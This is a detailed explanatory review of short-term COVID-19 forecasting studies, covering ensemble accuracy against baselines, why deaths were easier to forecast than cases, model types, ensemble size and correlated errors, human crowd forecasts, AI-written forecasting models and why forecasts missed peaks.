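Both studies give average scores for an ensemble and for a baseline that repeats the latest count. The table shows the ensemble's score divided by the baseline's.

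| Ensemble WIS ÷ baseline WIS | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 2 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Oct–Dec 2020 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Poland, Oct–Dec 2020 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Germany, Jan–Apr 2021 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Poland, Jan–Apr 2021 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

From the first forecast week to the second, the ensemble's advantage shrank for cases but grew or stayed about the same for deaths, in both countries and both periods. Each figure is based on only 9 to 12 weekly forecasts, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between cases and deaths appears in every row.

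German cases in late 2020 were the hardest to forecast. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble's central estimate was off by an average of 37,620 cases a week, compared with 32,690 for the baseline. The baseline always predicts a flat line, which happened to suit this period because German cases were roughly flat for about half of it. Almost none of the models clearly beat the baseline for cases more than one or two weeks ahead.

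Most models beat the baseline in early 2021, even at four weeks. Restrictions changed less during those months, and cases rose or fell for long stretches, so a flat line was a poor forecast. Bracher and colleagues therefore also tested a baseline that extends the latest weekly growth rate if the last three counts have moved in one direction. This rule was much harder to beat for cases. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble had 13% less error than the rule for cases in Germany and 27% less in Poland. For deaths, it had 54% less error in Germany and 52% less in Poland. Much of the case forecasts' success came from trends that continued, while the death forecasts contained information beyond the trend.

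When Bracher and colleagues pooled the two periods, the ensemble's case forecasts were no better than the flat baseline at three and four weeks. Four weeks ahead, its 95% intervals contained only 13 of 19 weekly counts in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. Well-calibrated intervals would have missed about one count in each country. One unexpected turn can throw off several four-week forecasts in a row, so the 19 forecasts are not independent, but the shortfall matches the US and European results. For deaths, coverage was close to 95% even at four weeks.

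### Why forecasts of deaths did better

The largest study of death forecasts, by Cramer and colleagues, evaluated 28 US models from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen beat the baseline, compared with seven of 22 models that forecast state-level cases. The hub's ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of the weekly death counts.

Death forecasts also became less accurate further ahead, but the baseline worsened faster. Its average WIS rose from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four, and the number of models that beat it rose from 11 to 19. Reich and colleagues found that the ensemble's advantage over the baseline also grew, with its relative WIS for deaths improving from 0.67 at one week to 0.53 at four.

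The study by Cramer and colleagues ended before Omicron, so comparing it directly with the case results of Lopez and colleagues is a little unfair to the case forecasts. Reich and colleagues avoided this problem by examining cases and deaths together and stopping in September 2021. They still found higher coverage at four weeks for deaths (88%) than for cases (below 80%).

However, how successful the forecasts look depends on what they are compared with. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2022) compared US death forecasts with a simple time-series model. No team beat that model one week ahead, and only some did at three and four weeks. Cramer and colleagues found that the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the death counts in Florida's Delta wave and in North Dakota's wave of late 2020.

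The main reason for the difference is that reported cases give early warning of deaths. Suppose that 1% of people with a reported case die, always three weeks after the report. If a state has reported 10,000, 14,000 and 20,000 cases in the last three weeks, it will record 100, 140 and 200 deaths in the next three. A forecaster can predict this doubling without predicting any new infections. Only deaths in the fourth week depend on cases not yet reported. Real delays vary from person to person and the share who die changes over time, so forecasts are less exact than this. Still, 24 of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated used case counts as an input.

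This early warning helped forecasters anticipate turning points. Bracher and colleagues report that on 22 February 2021, the ensemble for Poland predicted that deaths would soon start to rise after a long decline. Deaths began to rise in early March and kept rising for longer than the central forecast had predicted.

Total case counts could also be a misleading guide to deaths. In November 2020, several models predicted that German deaths would level off, probably because total cases had. But cases were still increasing among the oldest people, who were the most likely to die, and deaths kept rising. Most of the models in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* did not separate cases by age.

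Case forecasts had no equivalent early warning, because that would have required a count of new infections, which did not exist. Lopez and colleagues point out that traditional surveillance offered no clear signal that came before cases. Adding data from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts modestly, while studies of wastewater had mixed results. Reich and colleagues found that such digital signals helped most when case numbers were stable and often stopped helping when cases rose quickly.

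Without such a signal, a case forecast more than two weeks ahead is accurate only if transmission and testing don't change, as Sherratt and colleagues note, or if the forecaster correctly guesses how they will change.

Sherratt and colleagues also suggest reasons besides early warning why deaths were easier to forecast than cases. The time from infection to death varies more than the time from infection to a case report, so a sudden spike in infections is spread over more weeks in the death counts, making them smoother. Health authorities reported deaths more consistently than cases and corrected them less often. In Europe, vaccination changed the number of deaths gradually, which may have helped models that extend a trend. None of the studies measured how much each reason contributed.

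US forecasts of hospital admissions fit the early-warning explanation. Admissions follow cases sooner than deaths do, and forecasts of admissions were reliable for longer than forecasts of cases but not for as long as forecasts of deaths. In September 2021 the hub stopped publishing admissions forecasts beyond 14 days. The long delay before deaths makes them easier to predict, but it also makes death forecasts less useful for controlling an outbreak, because the infections behind those deaths happened weeks earlier.

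## Which kinds of model did best, and did combining them help?

No kind of model consistently forecast COVID-19 better than the others. Combining models helped, but most of the gain came from the first four or so, because models tended to make the same mistakes at the same time. In Germany and Poland, a small group of people using their own judgement forecast cases better than an ensemble of models. By 2026, an AI system was writing models that matched or beat the US ensembles at forecasting hospital admissions.

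### Compartmental, statistical and mixed models

*Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) sorts the US hub's early models into statistical models, mechanistic models (which simulate transmission), and hybrids of the two. A team at Johns Hopkins University, for example, simulated an SEIR epidemic in each county, while the University of Texas at Austin added data on people's movements to a statistical model. Many teams built hybrids, which typically estimate features of the disease statistically and then put them into an epidemic model. Most of the statistical models were already turning into hybrids in 2020.

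One common hybrid is the renewal model, which Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, tested in real time. It calculates new infections from earlier ones:

infections(t) = R(t) × [w(1)·infections(t−1) + w(2)·infections(t−2) + …]

Here R(t) is the reproduction number on day t, and the weight w(k) is the share of onward infections that happen k days after a person is infected. The model estimates R(t) from recent data, keeps it constant for the coming weeks and spreads the resulting infections over later days to allow for reporting delays. Unlike a compartmental model, this version does not track how many people are still susceptible, so it extends the latest exponential trend indefinitely.

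*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, 2025) compared model types using 181,851 forecasts of cases and deaths from 47 models in the European hub between March 2021 and March 2023. Unadjusted average scores differed between types, but teams did not all forecast the same places and weeks, so a type could look good because its teams had easier targets. After adjustment for country, date, phase of the epidemic, forecast horizon and differences between individual models, little systematic difference remained.

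Models built for a single country did slightly better than models that covered several, but the evidence for this was weak. With only 47 models split among five types, the study could have missed a modest difference between types.

*A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) also found that statistical models performed about as well as mechanistic ones. It suggests that knowledge of how a disease spreads matters more for questions about vaccination or new variants than for short-term forecasts.

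Tracking how many people are still susceptible adds little to a forecast over a few weeks. Suppose 60% of a population is susceptible and 1% of the population becomes infected each week. After four weeks, 56% is still susceptible, so a reproduction number of 1.2 falls only to 1.12 if nothing else changes. A compartmental model would therefore forecast slightly slower growth than a statistical model that extended the trend. A new restriction or a change in testing could easily have a larger effect, and neither model would predict it.

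Model rankings were also unstable. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* tested 14 models on widely varied simulated outbreaks, using each to forecast the number of hospital patients one and two weeks ahead. Every model was the best at some point and the worst at another.

Some hybrids have done well in tests on past data. In *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025) used the SIR equations to generate a library of outbreaks with basic reproduction numbers from about 1.1 to 19.2. Their method compares the five latest observations with segments of those outbreaks, finds the 4,422 closest matches and takes the median of what followed them. Its average WIS was lower than that of 76% of the US hub models it was compared with over the early pandemic. Murph and colleagues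 chose the method's settings using only simulated data, which reduces the risk that they tuned it to the outcome. But they designed it years later, whereas the hub teams had to forecast a new disease as it spread.

### A test on London's first wave

Compartmental models can do much worse than a simple baseline when their assumptions are wrong. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on weekly COVID-19 deaths in London from March to July 2020. Both used an SEIR model with 16 age groups and an added state for deaths.

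The first model simulated the epidemic many times with an element of chance and kept the simulations closest to the recorded deaths. The second was a physics-informed neural network, a network that learns to follow a set of equations as well as to fit data. Its training minimized

loss = data error + α × equation error

where the equation error measures how far the network's output departs from the epidemic equations, and α sets how much that matters. Rama and colleagues trained the network once on simulated epidemics, then used it each week to estimate the reproduction number and forecast the next four weeks.

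They also tested both models on new infections in two simulated epidemics. The table gives each model's WIS divided by the baseline's, averaged over all four horizons.

| Test | Neural network | Simulation model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic, R₀ = 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Simulated epidemic, R₀ = 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Deaths in London, 2020 | 2.63 | 3.88 |

Both models easily beat the baseline on the simulated epidemics, which followed the same equations as the models, with a constant R₀. In London, people changed their behaviour and the government imposed restrictions, but neither model allowed for this, so both kept predicting growth that did not happen. During the rise and around the peak, they overestimated deaths by a factor of about two one week ahead, and by a factor of about four to seven at three and four weeks. Their 90% intervals contained the recorded deaths only 39% and 44%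 of the time, compared with 79% for the baseline.

Using only the last five weeks of data reduced the network's errors by 5% to 16%, but they were still more than twice as large as the baseline's. The simulation model's errors barely changed.

Rama and colleagues kept both models simple so that they could compare the methods fairly. They tested the models on deaths, not cases, in a single wave. Many forecasting teams updated their estimate of transmission as behaviour changed, so the compartmental model's poor result is mainly evidence against assuming constant transmission, not against compartmental models in general.

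### How a median ensemble works

If no one can tell in advance which model will do best, combining several into an ensemble avoids relying on a bad one. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that the ensemble was rarely the best COVID-19 model but usually beat most of the individual models.

Because a median ensemble takes the median at each quantile, it can hide disagreement between teams. Suppose three teams give these 95% prediction intervals for next week's cases:

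| Forecast | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Team B | 14,000 | 18,000 |
| Team C | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Median ensemble | 14,000 | 18,000 |

The ensemble's interval is the same as Team B's and as narrow as each of the other teams', even though the teams disagree so much that at least two of their intervals must miss the count.

Another method, the linear pool, averages the probabilities the teams give each possible count. If each team's forecast is bell-shaped, the pooled 95% interval runs from about 8,500 to 23,500, so disagreement between teams makes the forecast less certain. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) used a linear pool to combine experts' predictions from February to May 2020, when few models were public.

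Taking the median of the teams' forecasts keeps one faulty forecast from distorting the ensemble, but it also keeps one team's correct prediction of a turning point from changing the result. If four of five teams expect cases to keep rising and the fifth expects a fall, the ensemble will predict a rise.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Averaging reduces errors most when some models are too high while others are too low, and much less when they all miss in the same direction. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, tested for shared errors in a subset of the US hub's case models between July 2020 and December 2022. They subtracted the observed count from each one-week-ahead forecast and calculated the correlation between the models' errors. A correlation of 1 means that two models' errors rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no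 linear relationship.

The average correlation was about 0.60. When Dudley and Eisenberg grouped models with similar errors together, the average correlation within groups was 0.82 with three groups and 0.91 with four. They conclude that the ensemble contained only a few distinct families of models. They attribute this to the teams using similar methods and relying on the same data, mainly counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths.

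To show how much difference this makes, they imagine 28 unbiased models, each with 95% of the baseline's error. They calculate that if the errors were independent, the average of the 28 forecasts would have 0.95/28, or about 0.03, times the baseline's error. This is wrong because averaging independent errors divides their variance by 28, and the typical size of an error is proportional to the square root of the variance. The correct figure is 0.95/√28, or about 0.18, so the ideal ensemble would have 82% less error than the baseline rather than 97% less.

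For N equally good, unbiased models whose errors all have correlation ρ with each other, the general formula is

typical error of the average = typical error of one model × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

The table applies it to models that each have 0.95 times the baseline's error.

| Number of models | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
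| 8 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 28 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

After the correction, correlation still greatly reduces the benefit of combining models, so Dudley and Eisenberg's main point holds. At a correlation of 0.60, four models provide about three quarters of the improvement that 28 provide. Even an unlimited number of models could not bring the error below 0.74. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to median ensembles.

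Dudley and Eisenberg compare their ideal ensemble with the US hub's actual one. The actual ensemble's error was 0.66 times the baseline's, compared with 0.87 times for the median model and 0.67 times for the best. These figures are for forecasts of deaths, whereas the correlations are for cases. The formula gives the same improvement, from 0.87 to 0.66, for 28 models with a correlation of about 0.56, so the two sets of figures are reasonably consistent. The ensemble was only 1% better than the best model, but nobody knew beforehand which model would be best.

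### How many models, and how different?

Dudley and Eisenberg recommend that hubs reward models for adding new information to the ensemble, even if they are less accurate on their own. Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from diversity in European forecasts.

They used forecasts of cases and deaths for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, issued weekly from March 2021 to March 2022. For each country, they built median ensembles from the possible combinations of models that had forecast together for at least half that period. They then compared the WIS of these ensembles with that of an ensemble of all available models.

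Larger ensembles were generally more accurate, with the biggest improvements coming as they grew from two models to four. Almost all ensembles of at least four models beat the baseline. The difference between the best and worst combinations also shrank as ensembles grew, so the choice of models mattered less. It shrank partly because large ensembles drawn from the same pool share many models, but it was already shrinking among small ensembles, some of which had no models in common.

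Ensembles that mixed mechanistic, hybrid and statistical models were not clearly better than ensembles of a single model type. Ensembles also did not do better when their members' predictions were further apart.

The two papers disagree less than it seems. The early levelling-off that Becker and colleagues found is what the formula predicts when errors are strongly correlated. Models of different types can still make the same errors if they use the same case counts and all assume that the current trend will continue. Becker and colleagues tested whether models differed in type or in their predictions, not whether their errors were independent, and they suggest comparing error patterns in future work. Dudley and Eisenberg did not demonstrate that a more diverse ensemble forecasts better.

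The European data were also limited because few ensembles contained only one type of model, and the pool included no near-identical or clearly poor models. A very poor model can make an ensemble less accurate. In the English forecasts for winter 2024–25, including one experimental growth-rate model increased the error of small ensembles by up to 50% around December, on one of the measures used.

Choosing models by their recent record did not reliably help either. Each week, Becker and colleagues selected the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. Averaged across countries, these ensembles scored about the same as the ensemble of all models, whether or not better models got more weight. Selection often made forecasts of deaths worse. It most clearly improved forecasts of cases in Poland, but that may have been chance. A model that had done well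 in the past month might do badly in the next, especially if the epidemic changed direction.

Becker and colleagues advise organizers to collect about four to six models and take their unweighted median. Australia's official ensemble averaged only 3.03 models between 2020 and 2022, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*. The first Omicron wave was the only period when all four teams contributed, and it was also when the ensemble performed worst, so we can't tell from the Australian record whether the fourth model helped.

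### People against models

Bosse and colleagues asked whether models forecast better than people using their own judgement. From October 2020 to March 2021, volunteers used a website to predict weekly cases and deaths in Germany and Poland up to four weeks ahead. The site showed past counts and a default forecast that repeated the latest count. Volunteers could adjust the central estimate and the width of the uncertainty around it. The researchers then averaged the volunteers' forecasts into a crowd forecast.

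They compared the crowd with an ensemble of the other models in the German and Polish hub, and with two models of their own, the renewal model and what they called a convolution model, which predicted deaths as a share of earlier reported cases. The table shows each forecast's two-week-ahead WIS divided by the hub ensemble's, so a value below 1 means the forecast did better than the ensemble.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
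|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

At every horizon, the crowd forecast cases better than the ensemble did, but deaths worse. This fits the explanation that recent cases give early warning of deaths, since a model can calculate how many deaths will follow from reported cases, while people find that hard to judge by eye. The renewal model, which did not use case counts to forecast deaths, gave the worst death forecasts.

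When forecasting cases, people could use information that the models lacked. None of the forecasts predicted the November peak in Germany, but the crowd of human forecasters adapted fastest afterwards. They may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules introduced on 11 November. Human forecasts are therefore less useful for deciding whether to impose restrictions, since the forecasters may already have assumed that the government will act.

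The crowd was also very overconfident. Its 90% intervals for cases contained only 55% of the counts two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. It still had a better WIS than the ensemble because its central estimates were closer to the actual counts.

Only 32 people contributed to the crowd forecasts, 17 of them self-described experts, and a typical forecast combined six people's predictions. Most participants forecast only once, and the only two who took part every week were authors of the study. The hub ensemble was also small, with five other models on average. Still, *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* notes that a later British study also found that people did better on cases and the model ensemble did better on deaths.

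The German and Polish results also give some support to Dudley and Eisenberg's argument for new information. The convolution model forecast deaths less accurately than the hub ensemble, but adding it would have improved the ensemble at every horizon. For cases, adding both the crowd forecast and the renewal model reduced the ensemble's WIS by 10% two weeks ahead, even though the renewal model did badly alone.

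People's judgement was much less reliable over longer periods. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict the total impact of COVID-19 in the UK by the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists.

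| UK total by 31 December 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | about 11.8 |

Most infections never appeared in official counts, so Recchia and colleagues estimated the actual number by dividing recorded deaths by the estimated share of infected people who die.

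The experts' median prediction for deaths was less than half the actual number, but they did better than the public on all three questions. They also did better than the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. Both groups were badly overconfident, especially the public. Participants gave a range for each answer that they thought had a 75% chance of being right, but for infections, the range contained the estimated outcome for only 40% of experts and 8% of the public. The survey measured quick judgements by experts recruited through social media and by members of survey panels, not the forecasts of teams advising the government.

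### Models written by AI

More recently, researchers have used AI to write forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a forecasting program, and ERA runs it on past data and scores it. ERA then picks an earlier program for the language model to rewrite, favouring those that scored well but also trying less explored ones. Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

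Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on US hospital admissions for COVID-19 in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA developed and selected a model using data from the previous six weeks. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 25.9, which was 11% lower than the CDC hub ensemble's 29.1.

The system also combined pairs of existing methods. Of the 26 hybrids, 11 beat both methods they came from, and 10 beat the CDC ensemble over a three-week test. One successful hybrid combined a model based on the reproduction number with a statistical model that extended recent trends.

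But the comparison was unfair to the CDC ensemble. ERA used admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025, after hospitals and health departments had corrected many of the figures, while the hub's teams had only the provisional data. In their reanalysis, Bracher and Funk found no advantage for ERA where the latest figure had barely been revised, and they attributed virtually all of the 11% gain to the revisions.

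The nine forecasts with the biggest revisions, out of 1,430 combinations of state and week, accounted for 20% of the total difference in WIS between the CDC ensemble and ERA. In those nine, the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and ERA's was 88. Forecasts made on 28 December 2024, when holiday reporting was unreliable, accounted for 28% of the difference. Bracher and Funk still considered it impressive that an automated system could match the ensemble.

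A revised system then did well in real time, when it could not benefit from later corrections. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues entered it in the US hubs for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus during the 2025–26 season (*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, 2026). Its forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it ranked first for all three diseases. The revised system combined several AI-written models into an ensemble, whereas the earlier one had selected a single model for each period.

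## Why did forecasts miss rises and peaks?

Most case forecasts extended the recent trend, so they failed when the trend changed. Trends changed when people became more or less cautious, governments changed the rules or new variants spread. Each change took about two weeks to show up in the official count. Even a small error in the growth rate became a large error in the count after a few weeks.

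### How a small error grows

If cases double every 14 days, they will reach four times today's count in four weeks. But if the reproduction number drops to 1 today, new infections stay roughly level. Reported cases still rise for about two weeks because of the delay between infection and report, then level off at no more than about twice today's count. A forecast of continued growth would be at least twice the reported count by the fourth week, even if its growth rate was exactly right on the day the team made it.

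Forecasters don't know today's growth rate exactly either. On 7 July 2021, SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised the UK government, estimated that the epidemic in England was growing by 3% to 7% a day (*Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions*, 2021). At those rates, cases would multiply by 1.2 to 1.6 in one week and by 2.3 to 6.6 in four. The top of the four-week range is almost three times the bottom, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

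### Can anyone predict a turning point?

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, argue that nobody can calculate the date of a peak with certainty while an epidemic is still growing. They add a confined state to the SIR model, for susceptible people who stay at home and cannot catch the virus. People enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. The reproduction number then falls from R₀ towards

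R₀ × p / (p + q)

If this value is below 1, the lockdown produces a peak and the epidemic shrinks. If it is above 1, the lockdown only slows the growth, which continues until too few susceptible people remain to sustain it.

Growth slows whether or not a lockdown will produce a peak. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020), gives an example with q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day. Daily growth in infections falls from about 40% to about 2%, so the lockdown produces no peak. If p were 0.003, it would produce one. Yet after two weeks of confinement, the formulas give growth of 16.7% a day in the epidemic that never peaks and 16.2% in the one that does, a difference too small to detect in real case counts.

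Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's official counts up to 29 March 2020. The parameter values that fitted the data gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow the growth. Spain peaked around 18 April. The peak doesn't prove the 26% estimate wrong, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Even after the peak, a fit to data up to 9 May gave a range of about three months for when cases would fall below 1,000.

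Better data would not have removed the problem. When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to error-free simulated data from the growth phase, the plausible curves still spread far apart. The lockdown failed to control the simulated epidemic, and the fit had given it only a 3% chance of doing so. Perfect data thus removed most of the uncertainty about whether a peak was coming, but not about how large the epidemic would become. The test supports their advice to publish probabilities instead of a single predicted course.

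### People and governments react

In a basic SIR model, growth stops only when too few susceptible people remain. During the pandemic it often stopped much earlier. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* notes that many transmission models greatly overestimated spread, even within four weeks, because people and governments responded to worsening conditions, which kept exponential growth from lasting long.

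The same response can start the next wave. Rising deaths make people more cautious, which brings the reproduction number below 1. Once deaths have dropped, people relax and the reproduction number rises again. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, point out that this cycle keeps pulling the reproduction number back towards 1, where cases stay level. That helps to explain why so many models struggled to beat the hubs' flat baseline.

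A modeller who knew the date of every rule change could still have misjudged its effect, because people's behaviour did not depend only on the rules. Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, used cases, hospital admissions and deaths to infer how cautious people in England were at each point. Caution increased in June 2021 as concern about the Delta variant grew, although the government had relaxed restrictions in May. People also reacted quickly when restrictions began but returned to normal slowly when they ended.

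Few forecasting teams modelled these reactions. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* found only one model of COVID-19 deaths that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic worsened. One such model was IHME-CurveFit, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. In its main scenario, restrictions returned wherever projected deaths passed 8 per million people a day, according to Rahmandad and colleagues. Most compartmental models still assume constant contact patterns, according to *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, a 2026 paper.

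Forecasts can also affect the outcome. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* explains that people who hear that cases will surge may stay at home. The forecast then turns out too high partly because people believed it. A score such as the WIS does not separate this effect from ordinary forecast error.

### A new variant can hide in a falling count

A more transmissible variant can spread for weeks while total cases fall. Keeling and colleagues estimate that Delta was 67% more transmissible than Alpha, with a plausible range of 44% to 95%. Suppose a region reports 1,000 cases a week, 95% Alpha and 5% Delta. Suppose also that Alpha has a reproduction number of 0.9, so Delta's is about 1.5, and that each generation of infections takes a week. The table rounds the counts to the nearest ten.

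| Week | Alpha cases | Delta cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 690 | 170 | 860 |
| 6 | 500 | 570 | 1,070 |
| 8 | 410 | 1,280 | 1,690 |

The total falls for three weeks and then rises steeply, although neither reproduction number has changed. A model that extends the trend in the total would predict a continued decline in week 3. A model that tracks the variants separately could predict the rise, but only if laboratories have already identified Delta and someone has estimated how much faster it spreads.

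On 4 May 2021, Keeling's group at the University of Warwick projected that hospital admissions in England would stay roughly constant until the government lifted its last restrictions. Admissions instead began to climb during May and early June. People mixed less than the group had expected, which on its own would have made the projection too high, but Delta's extra transmissibility had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Forecasts made before Omicron appeared could not have included it.

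### Forecasters see each change late

Even a forecaster who understood all of these causes would have learned of a change late. The reproduction number that SPI-M-O published on 7 July 2021, between 1.2 and 1.5 for England, described transmission two to three weeks earlier. One or two unusual weeks may also reflect chance or a change in testing, so a cautious forecaster waits for more data before predicting a change in the trend.

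This delay explains why forecasts were typically too low during rises and too high after peaks. When growth speeds up, the latest data still show the slower growth of two weeks earlier, and when infections start to fall, reported cases are still rising.

### Do models with behavioural feedback forecast better?

Rahmandad and colleagues looked for features associated with accurate long-range forecasts. They analysed 490,210 central forecasts of weekly US deaths, made by 61 models in the US hub between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead. They compared the models' errors after adjusting for place, date and horizon. On average, accuracy worsened by 8% with each additional week ahead.

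Statistical models and ensembles beat most compartmental models over the first few weeks, but compartmental models did better beyond four or five weeks. One group of compartmental models did best on average at both short and long range. Before each forecast, their teams reset the number of people in each compartment to match the latest data, which prevents past errors from carrying over into the forecast. Only 9% of models did this, so the result comes from a handful of teams that may also have been more skilled in other ways. The European comparison that found little difference between model types covered only forecasts up to four weeks ahead, so it could not have detected a longer-range advantage.

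Several of the more accurate compartmental models also made some allowance for future changes in behaviour or policy. To test this feature directly, Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb, a small SEIR model in which the transmission rate falls as people perceive more risk. Perceived risk follows the recent death rate after a delay, which can be shorter when deaths are rising than when they are falling. The model also includes a seasonal effect and resets its states once before each forecast. It leaves out vaccines, variants, age groups and loss of immunity.

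Rahmandad and colleagues used SEIRb to forecast deaths in 53 US states and territories from 46 past dates. Its forecasts were more accurate than a median ensemble of the hub's models. It ranked in the top ten against the individual models at short range and second beyond five weeks. They then removed one feature at a time. Without behavioural feedback, the model did worse than the ensemble and most of the individual models. Resetting helped up to about eight weeks ahead, while the seasonal effect mattered more at longer range.

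This is good evidence that feedback helps, but it comes from a model built with hindsight. The test also stopped before Delta and covered only deaths. Rahmandad and colleagues note that forecasting cases may require a more complex model because the share of infections that gets reported varies over time and between states.

SEIRb's forecasts still contained useful information 20 weeks ahead, although the best models' advantage over a constant forecast stopped growing after about 12 weeks. This does not contradict Castro and colleagues, because a model can have a lower average error than a constant forecast over many places and weeks without predicting the date of any particular peak.

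### Damping a forecast before the peak

Teams can also correct a forecast without building a new model. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, borrow one part of the SIR model for this purpose. As infections accumulate in an SIR epidemic, the number of susceptible people shrinks by the factor

e^(−β × running total of the infectious share)

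Gibson and colleagues multiply an existing forecast by a similar factor:

adjusted forecast = original forecast × e^(−θ × running total of the original forecast)

The parameter θ sets the strength of the damping. When θ is zero, damping doesn't change the forecast. When θ is above zero, the damping factor shrinks as predicted admissions accumulate, so even a forecast of exponential growth eventually bends down.

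Suppose a region's hospitals admit 100 COVID-19 patients a week, and a model predicts that admissions will double every two weeks. With θ = 0.001, the correction works as follows.

| Week | Original forecast | Running total | Factor | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 141 | 0.87 | 123 |
| 2 | 200 | 341 | 0.71 | 142 |
| 3 | 283 | 624 | 0.54 | 152 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,024 | 0.36 | 144 |

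The original forecast quadruples in four weeks, but the adjusted one peaks in the third.

The method chooses θ by recreating the forecasts the model would have made on earlier dates and comparing them with what happened. It uses the θ that would have given the smallest total squared error. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, θ was zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so the correction changed nothing early in that wave. It improved forecasts before the second peak.

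Gibson and colleagues tested the method on three standard statistical models, using US hospital admissions rather than cases, from October 2020 to September 2023. ARIMA predicts from recent values and recent errors, Holt-Winters extends a smoothed level and trend, and the spline model extends a smooth curve. The table shows how much the method reduced each model's mean absolute error. The peak period is the first Omicron wave, from 1 January to 1 March 2022.

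| Model | Overall | Peak period | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| Holt-Winters | 12.5% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| Spline | 8.2% | 19.8% | −2.0% | 11.3% |

The average gain was 10.2% overall and 20.7% in the peak period. (The paper's abstract gives 9.1% overall, which does not match its results.) The correction made the spline model's one-week-ahead forecasts slightly worse, but between June 2021 and May 2023 it improved the US hub's ensemble by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks.

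Because the correction can only lower a forecast, it reduces overshooting at a peak but cannot help a model that misses a rise. It also needs data from an earlier wave, which nobody has at the start of a new disease. The formula is based on the loss of susceptible people, but θ comes from past errors, so the method corrects overshooting whatever the cause. The gains are therefore not evidence that waves ended because susceptible people ran out. Gibson and colleagues call the method a bias correction and advise testing it on past data before using it in real time.

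### The UK peak of July 2021

UK cases peaked in July 2021, just before the government lifted England's last restrictions, though many experts had expected cases to keep rising. Delta had been driving cases up since May. The government had postponed the final step from 21 June to 19 July to give more people time to get vaccinated.

On 7 July 2021, SPI-M-O warned that nobody could predict the timing of the peak until it had passed. The same day, the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, agreed that it could not predict the peak accurately, according to the minutes of the *Ninety-third SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 07 July 2021* (2021). But both groups reported that every modelled scenario showed extremely high levels of infection until at least the end of August. The central scenarios assumed that people would not change their behaviour as infections rose.

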